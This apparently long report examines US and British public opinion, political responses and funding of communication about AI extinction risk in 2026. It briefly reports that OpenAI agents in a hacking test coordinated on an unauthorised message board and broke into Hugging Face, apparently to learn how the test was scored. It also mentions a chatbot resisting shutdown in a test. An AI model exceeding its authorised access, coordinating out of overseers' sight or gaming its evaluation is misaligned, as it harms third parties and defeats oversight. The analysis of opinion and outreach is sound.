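Support for regulation is broad, and it predates the incidents of summer 2026. That spring, 75% of Americans told YouGov that AI should be more regulated, most of them "much more". In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. By the end of September, Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards even if they slowed development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News'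 *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted development to slow but not stop.

### How much they care

In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant warned that answers to such polls are easily swayed and don't affect how people vote. Another largely agreed, but thought the answers showed how the public would feel if AI became a prominent issue, and that they might make officials more interested in regulating it.

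A poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument in late May and early June 2026 showed a clear gap between what people think about AI and how much they prioritize it. A quarter thought AI could cause human extinction but didn't count AI among their most important issues. Only 6% of all voters polled listed it as one of their top two issues.

Shor's firm has the best comparison over time, although it covers less than a year. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 8,559 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th in importance, but it had risen more over the previous year than any other issue. In the autumn, Shor put it at 22nd, about level with crime, and said its salience had grown as much in the past week as in the whole previous year. His posts, as thezvi quotes them, include no dates or sample size, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

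AI still ranks just below the middle, 22nd of 39 issues. This is odd, since most voters think AI could threaten human survival, but people may feel that they can do nothing about it or that it is too far off to vote on. thezvi, who strongly favors more action on AI, also thought that salience remained low for now. Days before the November midterm elections, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that voters still didn't rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Election results are therefore a poor test of communication about AI risk.

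Trippenbach and colleagues argue that salience matters because politicians respond to what the public ranks as important. But a jump in salience within one week may fade before a politician decides whether to spend time on an AI bill.

### What legislators have done

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is the one good before-and-after survey of American officials, though it stops in 2023. It covers 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. These officials don't write national AI policy, but local rules sometimes influence state law.

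Hatz and colleagues also show why counting proposed bills is misleading. The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, yet Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14. Many of those 14 covered subjects that have little to do with catastrophe, such as police use of AI or deepfakes in political advertisements.

The events of autumn 2026 look much more relevant to AI risk, but most of them commit nobody to anything.

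| Political response, autumn 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|
| About six members of Congress join a meeting with Nate Soares | Nothing |
| A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue AI | Nothing, though the testimony becomes part of the record |
| California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI has to respond |
| Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a ban on developing superintelligence | Nothing unless it becomes law |

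President Trump rejected the idea behind Sanders's bill, arguing that America should lead the AI race. The subpoena is the only item here with legal force, and the official who issued it used powers he already had.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, testified at the hearing, along with the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models. An enthusiastic observer who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, reported that most of the senators already knew the details of the breach and used terms such as "misalignment" correctly. He said they took seriously the idea that AI systems might build their own successors, and that one senator asked whether Congress should simply make this illegal. Tenobrus thought every senator there wanted stricter liability for developers and new legislation. He also noted that they didn't necessarily go as far as discussing extinction, that each had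 a favourite policy to promote, and that this was one hearing with a small part of Congress.

Some laws passed without much public attention, although more attention may make a law easier to pass. In 2025, California adopted Senate Bill 53, which covers loss-of-control incidents. AI ranked only 29th in importance in January 2026, even after rising rapidly for a year, so it presumably ranked lower while legislators were working on the bill.

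### The breach and the resignation

Two events come up constantly in accounts of why politicians started paying attention. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face, which began on 11 July 2026 during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

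The second event was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who left in early September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which made it harder to dismiss the warning as marketing. His post spread very widely, and other current and former Anthropic employees gave similar warnings. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing development. thezvi says the breach sped up a process that was already under way and the resignation was its tipping point.

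### What caused the change

Communicators were active throughout this period, but their influence is hard to separate from ChatGPT's. After six years of tracking British opinion, YouGov (2023) found a sudden ten-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. Many people first used ChatGPT that year, and the Center for AI Safety released its statement the same year, so the poll can't separate their effects. Hatz and colleagues have the same problem with their surveys of American officials. They mention that many analysts credit ChatGPT for the surge in regulation, but they can't rule out other influences, and their second survey ran in the same weeks as the statement.

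People's own use of AI is one possible cause. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent AI users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who didn't use it. But use grew too slowly to explain a large change. The share of Americans using AI tools at least weekly rose from 32% in June 2025 to 37% in the spring of 2026. Even if use caused the entire 26-point gap, a five-point rise in use would add only about 1.3 points to national concern. Use may not cause the gap at all, since people who find AI interesting are more likely both to use it and to read about its dangers.

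Workers' fear for their own jobs hasn't tracked concern about extinction either. The share of American workers worried about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI was 35% in July 2023, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026, while concern about extinction fell by ten points and recovered.

Worry about other people's jobs did grow. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of people under 30 who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55%. Pew surveyed people in late June, before the breach involving rogue agents at Hugging Face, so general unease about AI was already growing by then.

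Jobs could also explain much of the rise in salience, because a voter who ranks AI as important may be thinking of employment. Shor found that 80% of voters expected widespread job losses within ten years, compared with the 64% who saw a threat to survival. Electricity bills are another possible explanation. HR NEWS says the backlash against data centres has less to do with abstract fears about AI than with the price of power.

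The effect of warnings from company leaders is harder to separate from other influences on opinion. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but this doesn't show that he convinced them. In the United States, 74% of people told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may still believe a distrusted executive who warns about his own product, but no poll has tested this directly.

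The most useful clue is the timing of the jump in salience, which Shor reported in the aftermath of Coxon's resignation. If the week he meant was in September, the previous year in his comparison includes the breach. In that case, a single week of warnings from insiders raised salience at least as much as the breach, two months of news coverage about it and everything else that year combined. This suggests that the warnings got attention that the breach alone had not. They may also have depended on the breach, because a researcher who says that AI could escape human control is easier to believe after some AI has already done so.

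The political divide is also hard to explain by events alone. Everyone could see news of the breach, yet conservatives were about as worried in September 2026 as in 2023. Liberals may have been responding to politicians they trust, such as Sanders, or to their growing dislike of technology companies. Neither party's position is fixed, and in the survey of local officials, support for regulation grew fastest among Republicans.

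Communicators probably affected how people understood the breach more than how many people noticed it. Without an explanation, people could have taken it for an ordinary security failure. According to Tenobrus, the senators reasoned that if today's models are somewhat misaligned and go on to build the next ones, people will understand each generation less. Alignment researchers and the people who popularise their work have made that argument for years. A few senators might have worked it out themselves after July, but they are unlikely to have come up with the same vocabulary.

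### A congressman and a book

In the best-known claim that one piece of communication changed a politician's mind, thezvi writes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* directly convinced Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, of existential risk. He says this laid the groundwork for Casar and others to react after the breach and the resignation, and he takes it as proof that Yudkowsky's methods work.

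The claim is plausible, and it is compatible with the flat line in YouGov's polls, because a book can change one influential reader without moving average opinion. But the evidence is a single sentence by a blogger who shares most of the book's worries. To check the claim, we would want Casar's own account, evidence of what he thought before he read the book, and something he did that a similar colleague who hadn't read it did not do. Casar would certainly have heard about the breach anyway, so the book's effect may have been to save him a few weeks of catching up. That would be valuable if Congress decides what to do during those weeks.

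One member's beliefs also do not easily become legislation. On 29 October 2026, House progressives introduced a resolution opposing a government bailout of AI companies if the investment bubble bursts. That position is reasonable but has no obvious bearing on extinction.

Nate Soares, the book's other author, described a wider change to *New York* magazine's Intelligencer. He said he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he went to Washington to see one representative, about six members came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Soares has an incentive to tell this story, but he is unlikely to have invented it, because other people in the room could contradict him. It shows that demand for explanations had grown and that MIRI was in a position to meet it. But the meeting took place after the breach and the resignation, so it doesn't show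 that MIRI created the demand.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's staff request meetings with legislators, explain the risk of losing control of AI, and ask them to publicly support binding regulation of the most powerful systems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from Superintelligence* (2025), ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, including members of both houses at Westminster and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign. Britain still had no law of the kind they were asking for.

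Influence is much easier to trace here than in Casar's case, because ControlAI knows whom it met and when, and the list of signatories is public. If a legislator who had never mentioned the subject endorsed the campaign the week after attending a briefing, the briefing probably influenced them. But legislators who accept such a meeting may already be sympathetic, and signing is a small step that doesn't commit them to any vote. Most British bills that become law also come from the government.

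ControlAI could measure how its meetings with members of Parliament affect what they say. It can't brief every member at once, so it could invite them in random order and compare the speeches and written questions of members already invited with those of members still waiting. It would have to include members who declined, to avoid counting only the sympathetic ones. The effect on laws would remain a matter of judgement, because Parliament passes a law for the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group.

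## Can spreading these ideas make matters worse?

A legislator who learns that AI could become extremely powerful may support a law to restrain it or decide that their own country has to build it first, and communicators can't choose which. 80,000 Hours, which recommends this kind of work to some of its readers, warns that it seems fairly easy to do harm by accident, for example by promoting a mistaken idea or making a good one sound sensationalist. Experiments have found little evidence that extinction stories distract individual readers from present harms, but researchers have tested the other possible harms much less.

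### Warnings that speed up AI

To explain why AI is dangerous, a communicator usually has to explain that it could be very powerful. Some listeners will see an opportunity in that, and others will want to build powerful AI before someone less careful does. If enough of them have money or talent, AI improves faster and researchers have less time to learn how to control it.

OpenAI is the best-documented example. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Three months later, in an email to Elon Musk reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google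 to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the founders' messages, includes his more detailed plan from that June, which made safety a "first-class requirement".

Musk gave a similar reason in court in April 2026, while suing OpenAI for allegedly betraying its non-profit mission. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced the company's whole history to an insult from Google's cofounder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist". Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as the AI survived. Musk concluded that the world needed the opposite of Google. He pledged $1 billion in donations, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025).

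Both men had reasons to make the founding sound noble, and Altman's email was a pitch to someone who already feared AI. But the email dates from long before the lawsuit and agrees with Musk's testimony, so fear of AI very probably did help to start OpenAI. (The jury sided with OpenAI, but the case was about what the company did with its mission, so the verdict doesn't settle where the idea came from.)

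*Superintelligence* in particular is harder to blame. Altman had clearly read it, but his email to Musk doesn't mention it. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel with Page to 2013, a year before the book came out, so Musk was probably worried already. Altman has given more credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In February 2023 he posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but he was still a founder saying that the warnings had this effect.

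Nobody can say how much later today's AI would have arrived without OpenAI. In the comments on *OpenAI Email Archives*, one reader argued that slightly clearer thinking and communication between Musk and Page might have kept Musk out of the race. Another thought that people as ambitious as Musk and Altman would have found some other reason to build AI themselves. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so somebody would presumably have built powerful AI eventually. But OpenAI probably sped this up, first by being a second well-funded competitor and later by releasing ChatGPT.

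Altman seems to have understood the warning. He accepted that AI was dangerous but assumed that nobody could stop it. A clearer explanation of the danger wouldn't have changed his conclusion, though a convincing case that governments could slow AI down might have. Communicators therefore have reason to explain possible remedies as well as risks.

The argument is weaker now that AI is a major industry. In 2015 Altman planned to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, so the beliefs of a few dozen people mattered a great deal. Investors in 2026 are unlikely to learn from a YouTube video that AI could be powerful. But warnings can still produce new competitors. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, launched xAI the same year.

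Governments may be the larger concern today. When Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, President Trump answered that America should lead the AI race. Some viewers of *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, 80,000 Hours' video about the *AI 2027* scenario, disliked how it presented AI as a contest between the United States and China. A defence official who remembers only the contest may well spend more on winning it. We don't know of a government programme that began this way, but communicators who brief officials should probably say less about what the winner gains and more about why the winner might lose control of its AI too.

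### Ideas that change as they spread

Altman got the argument more or less intact from a book and a blog. Most people get it in shorter forms, often second-hand. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) explains how complicated ideas lose fidelity, or accuracy, as people pass them on, like the message whispered from player to player in the children's game of telephone. Vaughan worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism community, and the model helped persuade the charity to do less in the mass media.

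The charity had learned this from experience. Some of its early members promoted "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. A philosopher wrote a 15-page paper on when this makes sense, including whether someone else would have taken the job anyway. The press turned it into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." People who came across the idea this way might reject it and never read the longer argument. If so, publicity could win a few supporters quickly but reduce the total number who are eventually persuaded.

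Vaughan judges a form of communication by its breadth, its depth, the environment in which people receive it, and whether the communicator can use feedback to improve it. Here is how a very short video about AI risk compares with a book.

| | One-minute video | Book |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One point, such as a chatbot that resisted shutdown in a test | The whole argument and the main objections |
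| Depth | A sentence or two of explanation | Several pages on each step |
| Environment | People are scrolling between unrelated clips | Readers have chosen to spend hours on the subject |
| Feedback | Comments arrive within hours, and a better video can follow the next day | Reviews arrive after printing, when changes have to wait for a new edition |

The book does better on everything except feedback. But far more people hear about a book than read it. Someone who knows only the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could take "it" to mean any AI, though the book is about superintelligence built with anything like present methods. If each retelling kept 80% of an argument's qualifications (an invented figure), about half would be left after three retellings, from the book to a podcast to a clip to a conversation (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

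Viewers of long videos may also miss caveats because they stop watching early. The average viewer of *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* watched 29% of it, or a little under ten minutes, so a caveat near the end would have reached only a minority of the audience.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* favours spreading ideas in person, locally and in nuanced research. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong* is a reply by a campaigner who has used social media for political causes for over six years and trained more than 500 activists. The campaigner agrees that conversations, books and podcasts should be the main ways to spread the ideas, but thinks staying off social media is a mistake, because other people will discuss the ideas there anyway. Newcomers will then meet an "almost you", a slightly wrong version of the ideas that nobody corrects. This seems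 right for AI risk, which is now so prominent that careless communicators will discuss it even if careful ones stay silent.

Vaughan later acknowledged that the original model left out how much harm each misunderstanding does. Someone who thinks AI will hate humans has misunderstood the argument, which only requires an AI whose aims conflict with ours. But they may support the same safety tests as someone who understood it. Concluding that the first country to build superintelligence will safely rule the world is a much more dangerous mistake. A communicator with only one minute could reasonably tolerate the first mistake and use the time to prevent the second.

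There is little direct evidence that a poor first explanation makes people harder to persuade later. *Effective outreach* (rsturrock, 2021) proposes a good way to test this for effective altruism. Participants would read strong, weak or unrelated arguments, and researchers would then measure how open they were to the movement's principles. This is only a proposal, so there are no results. The same design would work for AI risk, perhaps with a bad short video in place of the weak arguments.

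### Recruits who end up at AI companies

In 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel called AI in Context. Its first video told viewers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are trying to build human-level AI, might cause a catastrophe. An academic who had once written a report with OpenAI researchers followed the video's links, which led prominently to careers advice and then to a job board where three of the top five jobs were at these companies. The academic eventually found an article about whether to work at such companies, but the link to it was much less obvious.

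The academic argued that some safety work at the companies had helped them ship products and improve their systems, and that respected safety staff had made the public trust the companies too much. Meanwhile, universities lost people who could have criticised the industry from outside. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario the video told, was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth to be able to criticise OpenAI after leaving.

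Another critic in the same discussion asked why 80,000 Hours listed jobs at AI companies at all. A staff member replied that its job board excludes roles at the leading companies that involve making AI more capable, and includes safety roles only if they seem to really contribute to safety. The staff member said the charity might be wrong about particular jobs and wanted to hear about those. It would never list a job it considered harmful in the hope that its readers would do less harm there than other people, because that would be "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". The policy is clear, but it doesn't explain why company jobs appeared so near the top in the week of the launch. The academic had suggested moving them down, labelling them, or making people read the article first.

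A year earlier, a third critic had asked 80,000 Hours to drop OpenAI from its job board. The critic said OpenAI had promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power but delivered far less, and had used exit agreements to stop former staff from criticising it. The charity replied that it had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, after news stories about the company the month before. In response to the criticism, it also reworded its disclaimers to sound less like an endorsement. Critics doubted that disclaimers could do much when the board's slogan is that its jobs are handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. One of them added that someone who learns about OpenAI jobs only from a charity's website is unlikely to change the company from within. This seems a little unfair, since a security engineer may know of OpenAI without having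 considered working there.

The number of people affected is probably small. The academic assumed that 1% of viewers would consider a new career, which for 8.9 million views would be 89,000 people. If each of them visited the website once, and the website led to jobs at its 2024 rate of one for every 16,000 to 47,000 visits, the video would lead to between two and six jobs, only some of them at AI companies. The same calculation implies that the benefit of recruiting people through the video is small too, so supporters can't use it to dismiss the harm and still claim a large benefit.

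Whether the few who do join an AI company make things better or worse depends mainly on what the job is and whether they could leave if it changed. The selection of AI jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board also matters more than it did, because the board has dropped mid-career and senior jobs unrelated to transformative AI (*Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). Experienced visitors who don't want to work for an AI company now find fewer alternatives there outside the field.

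### Lost trust, party politics and despair

If people warn of a disaster that doesn't happen, audiences may ignore their later warnings about one that does. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have since cited the episode as a case of crying wolf. Audiences may mistake a precaution for a failed prediction, even though someone can fasten a seat belt without expecting a crash.

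*AI 2027* could become a clearer case, because it has a year in its title. If 2027 passes quietly, many people will remember the doomers as wrong, even though the lead author expected a slightly longer wait. The opposite mistake is just as possible. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the 80,000 Hours podcast host describes recording a video on why experts had come to expect human-level AI later than before. By the time he published it, many of them had started changing their minds again. The well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

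No study has measured how a failed forecast about AI affects trust in the people who made it. In YouGov polls, concern about AI ending humanity fell between 2023 and late 2024, which could reflect some fatigue, but the novelty of ChatGPT was also wearing off. Concern had recovered by the spring of 2026, so if the early warnings did reduce trust in communicators, the loss doesn't seem to have been permanent. Viewers could also lose trust in a creator who turns out to have hidden a payment.

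Party politics could do more lasting damage. If voters come to see AI risk as one party's cause, the other party may oppose sensible laws for that reason alone, and policy could reverse with each election. The divide YouGov found between liberals and conservatives suggests this has begun. We can't say communicators caused it, although Jeffrey Ladish's viral videos with Sanders may have linked AI risk to one side.

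A channel can be drawn into a political argument without taking a side. AI in Context's second video was about xAI's chatbot Grok, which had called itself MechaHitler, and viewers complained both that the video was too soft on Musk and that it was too hard on him or "woke". Very few seemed angry, according to the channel, which suggests that a careful script can cover a subject like this without angering many viewers. One story about AI worked with both conservatives and liberals in the focus groups, which also suggests that political division isn't inevitable. Communicators would learn much more from an experiment than from national polls. It could show Democrats and Republicans the same message from a Democratic senator, a Republican senator or a scientist, then ask all of them whether they support a particular law.

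The tone of a message may also put people off. In the discussion under *OpenAI Email Archives*, one participant thought Yudkowsky's forceful podcast appearances had done harm, because listeners who feel talked down to start looking for reasons to disagree. Another advised reading the YouTube comments on those podcasts instead of relying on people who already disliked him. The comments aren't reliable evidence either, since commenters have usually chosen to listen to the podcast.

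The evidence that these ideas cause despair also comes mostly from comments. One viewer of *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* felt dread and helplessness, even after noticing the careers links at the end, and worried about students who would graduate after 2027. Another had avoided *AI 2027* to protect their mental health, but found that the presenter's manner got them through the dark parts. The experiments on AI risk messages measured beliefs and preferences rather than lasting distress, so we don't know how common either reaction is. It would be easy to ask viewers about their mood and plans a month later.

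Offering people a useful next step would probably reduce despair, but communicators don't always have one. After two videos with over 11 million views between them, 80,000 Hours wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but still wasn't sure what to suggest. Emailing a representative is easy and suits almost everyone, but few people are suited to a career change, and a 16-year-old who hears that this is the main way to help may feel more helpless than before.

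### Precautions

Communicators most often protect themselves by asking other people to check their work. AI in Context sends its scripts to colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers, some of whom must approve the final version. One round of editing can produce more than 200 comments. This should catch most factual errors, although the team was still working on its first two scripts at the last minute, when reviewers have the least time. Reviewers who share the team's worries may also overlook an alarmist tone, so it makes sense to include someone who doubts the argument.

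Stating uncertainty takes a few words. A forecast can include a range of dates and the date it was made, so that people can later judge it fairly. The uncertainty needs to appear where the audience will see it, in the first minute of a video or in the headline or first paragraph of an article. *AI 2027* explained its uncertainty in the text, too late to correct the impression the title had made.

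80,000 Hours suggests that academics experiment on a small scale, such as with a blog or podcast, before they try to become public intellectuals. A mistake in front of 200 readers is easy to correct. Larger channels can run small trials too. AI in Context uses YouTube's tool for comparing titles and thumbnails to find the version that attracts more viewers. The tool doesn't measure whether those viewers understood the video, and a creator who relies on it alone may gradually choose more frightening titles.

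A better test of whether a message survives retelling would work like the game of telephone. The creator shows a draft script to ten people outside the field, asks each to explain it to a friend the next day, and then asks the friends what they heard. If most of the friends think the danger is robots with guns, or that America has to win a race, the script needs work. This would take perhaps a weekend. It wouldn't reveal slow changes such as political polarisation. It would also probably miss the risk of prompting someone to start an AI company, because ten ordinary viewers are very unlikely to include a future founder.

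Someone should also follow every link under the video as a new viewer would, and do it again a month later. 80,000 Hours added links from its AI company listings to its article about whether to work at such companies, but its staff accidentally removed them while changing a database, and nobody noticed for a few weeks.

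## Who pays for messages about AI, and does it compromise them?

Viewers may wonder who paid for a video even if all its facts are right and all its links work. Most people who communicate about AI full time rely on outside funding. By late 2026, each side of the debate was accusing the other of running a paid campaign.

### What the payer controls

| Form of payment | What the payer usually decides | Example |
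|---|---|---|
| Donations from the audience | Whether to keep giving | Robert Miles's supporters on Patreon |
| Grant | Which project to support, and whether to renew | The Long-Term Future Fund's $60,000 for Miles |
| Fellowship | Who gets in, and sometimes the range of subjects | Tarbell's placements in newsrooms |
| Salary | The final wording | In-house staff at the Center for AI Safety |
| Sponsored content | The subject and main points, sometimes every word | The video that ControlAI paid another channel to make |
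| Advertising | Everything in the advertisement | 80,000 Hours' advertisements on social media |

The middle column covers only formal control. A foundation that never reads a script can still turn down next year's application, and a creator who knows this may drop a subject without being asked. Small donors can have a similar effect. Shapira (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, asked viewers to help keep his show, Doom Debates, running. No single viewer has much power over the show, but people who fund a show with that name presumably want to hear about doom. A host who came to think the danger was small might lose many of them at once.

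An employer has the most control over what a communicator says, but hardly anyone is misled, because the audience can see whose account it is. The source is less clear when employees recruit outsiders to spread the message. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety advertised a social media job at $120,000 to $160,000 a year. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (roughly, "Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026) quotes the advertisement's phrase "build the amplifier network", referring to creators and video clippers who would keep spreading the center's material. Huxiu sees this as opinion produced to an industrial standard, but a vaccination charity might advertise much the same job. Viewers mainly need to know whether people in the network post because they agree or because someone pays them.

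### Who funds the warnings

The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set it up to give away their fortune. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that critical stories in Politico had bothered the organisation, and that it hired more political communications staff around the time it changed its name.

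The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This created a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. For most of the movement's history, its money did not go to mass outreach.

Another donor is Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article, lists the fund's 2025 grant recommendations, including $516,000 for Encode AI, which helped shape California's AI legislation; $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute; and over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads.

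Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Critics rightly see a conflict of interest, but its direction depends on the policy. An Anthropic shareholder would presumably lose a lot of money if frontier AI were halted worldwide, but might gain from a licensing rule that Anthropic could meet more easily than its smaller rivals. The investment is therefore a better reason to scrutinize licensing proposals than to doubt someone who wants the whole industry to stop.

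The Future of Life Institute receives donations, including some from Elon Musk's foundation, and funds other people's work. In February 2026, the institute announced Protect What's Human, a campaign for stricter regulation with up to $8 million for its first stage. According to Huxiu, the first advertisements went to five states, with $1.2 million for North Carolina. They showed children on bicycles, farmers, carpenters and young parents, and almost no technology. The institute's announcement also quoted Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Her testimony is strong evidence that chatbots can endanger teenagers, but it has little bearing on whether people could lose control of a superintelligence.

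A public relations firm called People First recruits creators for the campaign. It looks for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, and accepts people with few followers. Creators write to a common framework, revise their drafts, publish, and are paid 10 to 15 working days later. A teacher who makes one of these videos may well believe every word, but viewers would probably interpret it differently if they knew the campaign had been looking for a teacher.

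Humans First, which calls itself a conservative social movement and opposes new data centres, raises the same problem for a whole organisation. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) cites findings by NBC News and Fox News that the Center for AI Safety lent the group its start-up money and that the group's first listed employees were on the center's staff. Fox also found that the group's "huge" protests in July were sparsely attended and that Green Party figures helped organise some of them.

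Some of President Trump's allies suspect that Humans First is "astroturf", a campaign that hides rich backers behind what look like ordinary citizens. Its supporters might want to know about the loan. But the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release, and the loan doesn't explain why Bannon agrees with the group. Townhall illustrates its own exposé with posts from the Innovation Council, which promotes Trump's AI plan.

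### The offer that Sabine Hossenfelder refused

On 5 September 2026, the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about being offered money to say that AI will kill everyone. In Huxiu's retelling, a lobbying firm offered her a high fee and sent a finished script that specified which papers to cite, which warnings to repeat and how frightened to look. She could change very little of the script, and she turned the offer down.

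The firm would not tell Hossenfelder whose money it was. The offer can't be traced any further, so there is no sponsor's account to compare with hers. It would be unfair to blame the Future of Life Institute or ControlAI just because both pay creators. The client may not have seen the script, since an agency could have written it to win the contract. But if her account is accurate, this was a very bad form of sponsorship. She could not have told her audience who the funder was, whereas creators who take money from the institute's Digital Media Accelerator have to say where it came from.

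She also said that people pay for messages of both doom and optimism about AI, and that most of these deals never become public. Nobody can easily check how many stay secret, but payments for optimistic messages are well documented.

### Lifestyle videos about beating China

Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). When the nonprofit started in October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its purpose as promoting the industry's legislative agenda, above all federal regulation of AI in place of state laws. Its conventional advertisements were fairly mild. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes one that argued lawmakers should protect children, jobs and intellectual property through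 standards that let American companies win.

WIRED later uncovered a campaign that used influencers. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarises WIRED's reporting, the first phase used ordinary lifestyle posts, such as family routines and productivity tips, that spoke well of American AI. In the second phase, agencies asked creators to warn that China's progress threatened American jobs, privacy and security. In the suggested scripts, creators gave this warning while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they disliked the emphasis on China or didn't want to turn their daily life into political messaging.

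In *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article that draws partly on WIRED, itbb reports that an agency called SM4 offered creators $5,000 a video in April 2026. It looked for women who posted about family life and had left-of-centre audiences. One sample script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" A viewer might guess that the line was scripted, but not that the money came from a group with ties to AI executives and investors.

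The super PAC Leading the Future says it has raised more than $140 million in donations and commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who is among the largest. OpenAI told WIRED that the company itself had given the super PAC no money and had no organisational relationship with it. Brockman's support is consistent with that statement, and the separation leaves OpenAI free to disown a script that embarrasses it.

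People at the same company can take different sides in the AI debate. Gizmodo reported that the organiser of a planned rival group in favour of AI safety expected money from Anthropic executives and employees, and had also talked to wealthy donors from OpenAI.

Another campaign was harder to trace. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* followed shortened links on X and found that many passed through the same tracking address before reaching an article. The address appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks, sign-ups and other results. Model Republic concludes that the company has probably paid over 80 influencers to promote articles about AI in at least two dozen campaigns. Many of the articles defended chip sales to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Only three took a cautious view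 of AI.

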